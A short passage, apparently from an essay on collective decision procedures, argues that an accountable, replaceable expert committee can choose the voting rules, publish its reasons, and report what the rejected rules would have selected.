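Leaving the final choice to experts is defensible if they are accountable for it. Dietrich allows for a committee, perhaps elected by the group, whose views on procedure would stand in for everyone's. The committee could publish its reasons before the vote and, afterward, what the rules it rejected would have selected. Someone other than the developer should be able to replace its members, because the developer also shapes the default that applies whenever a statement fails.
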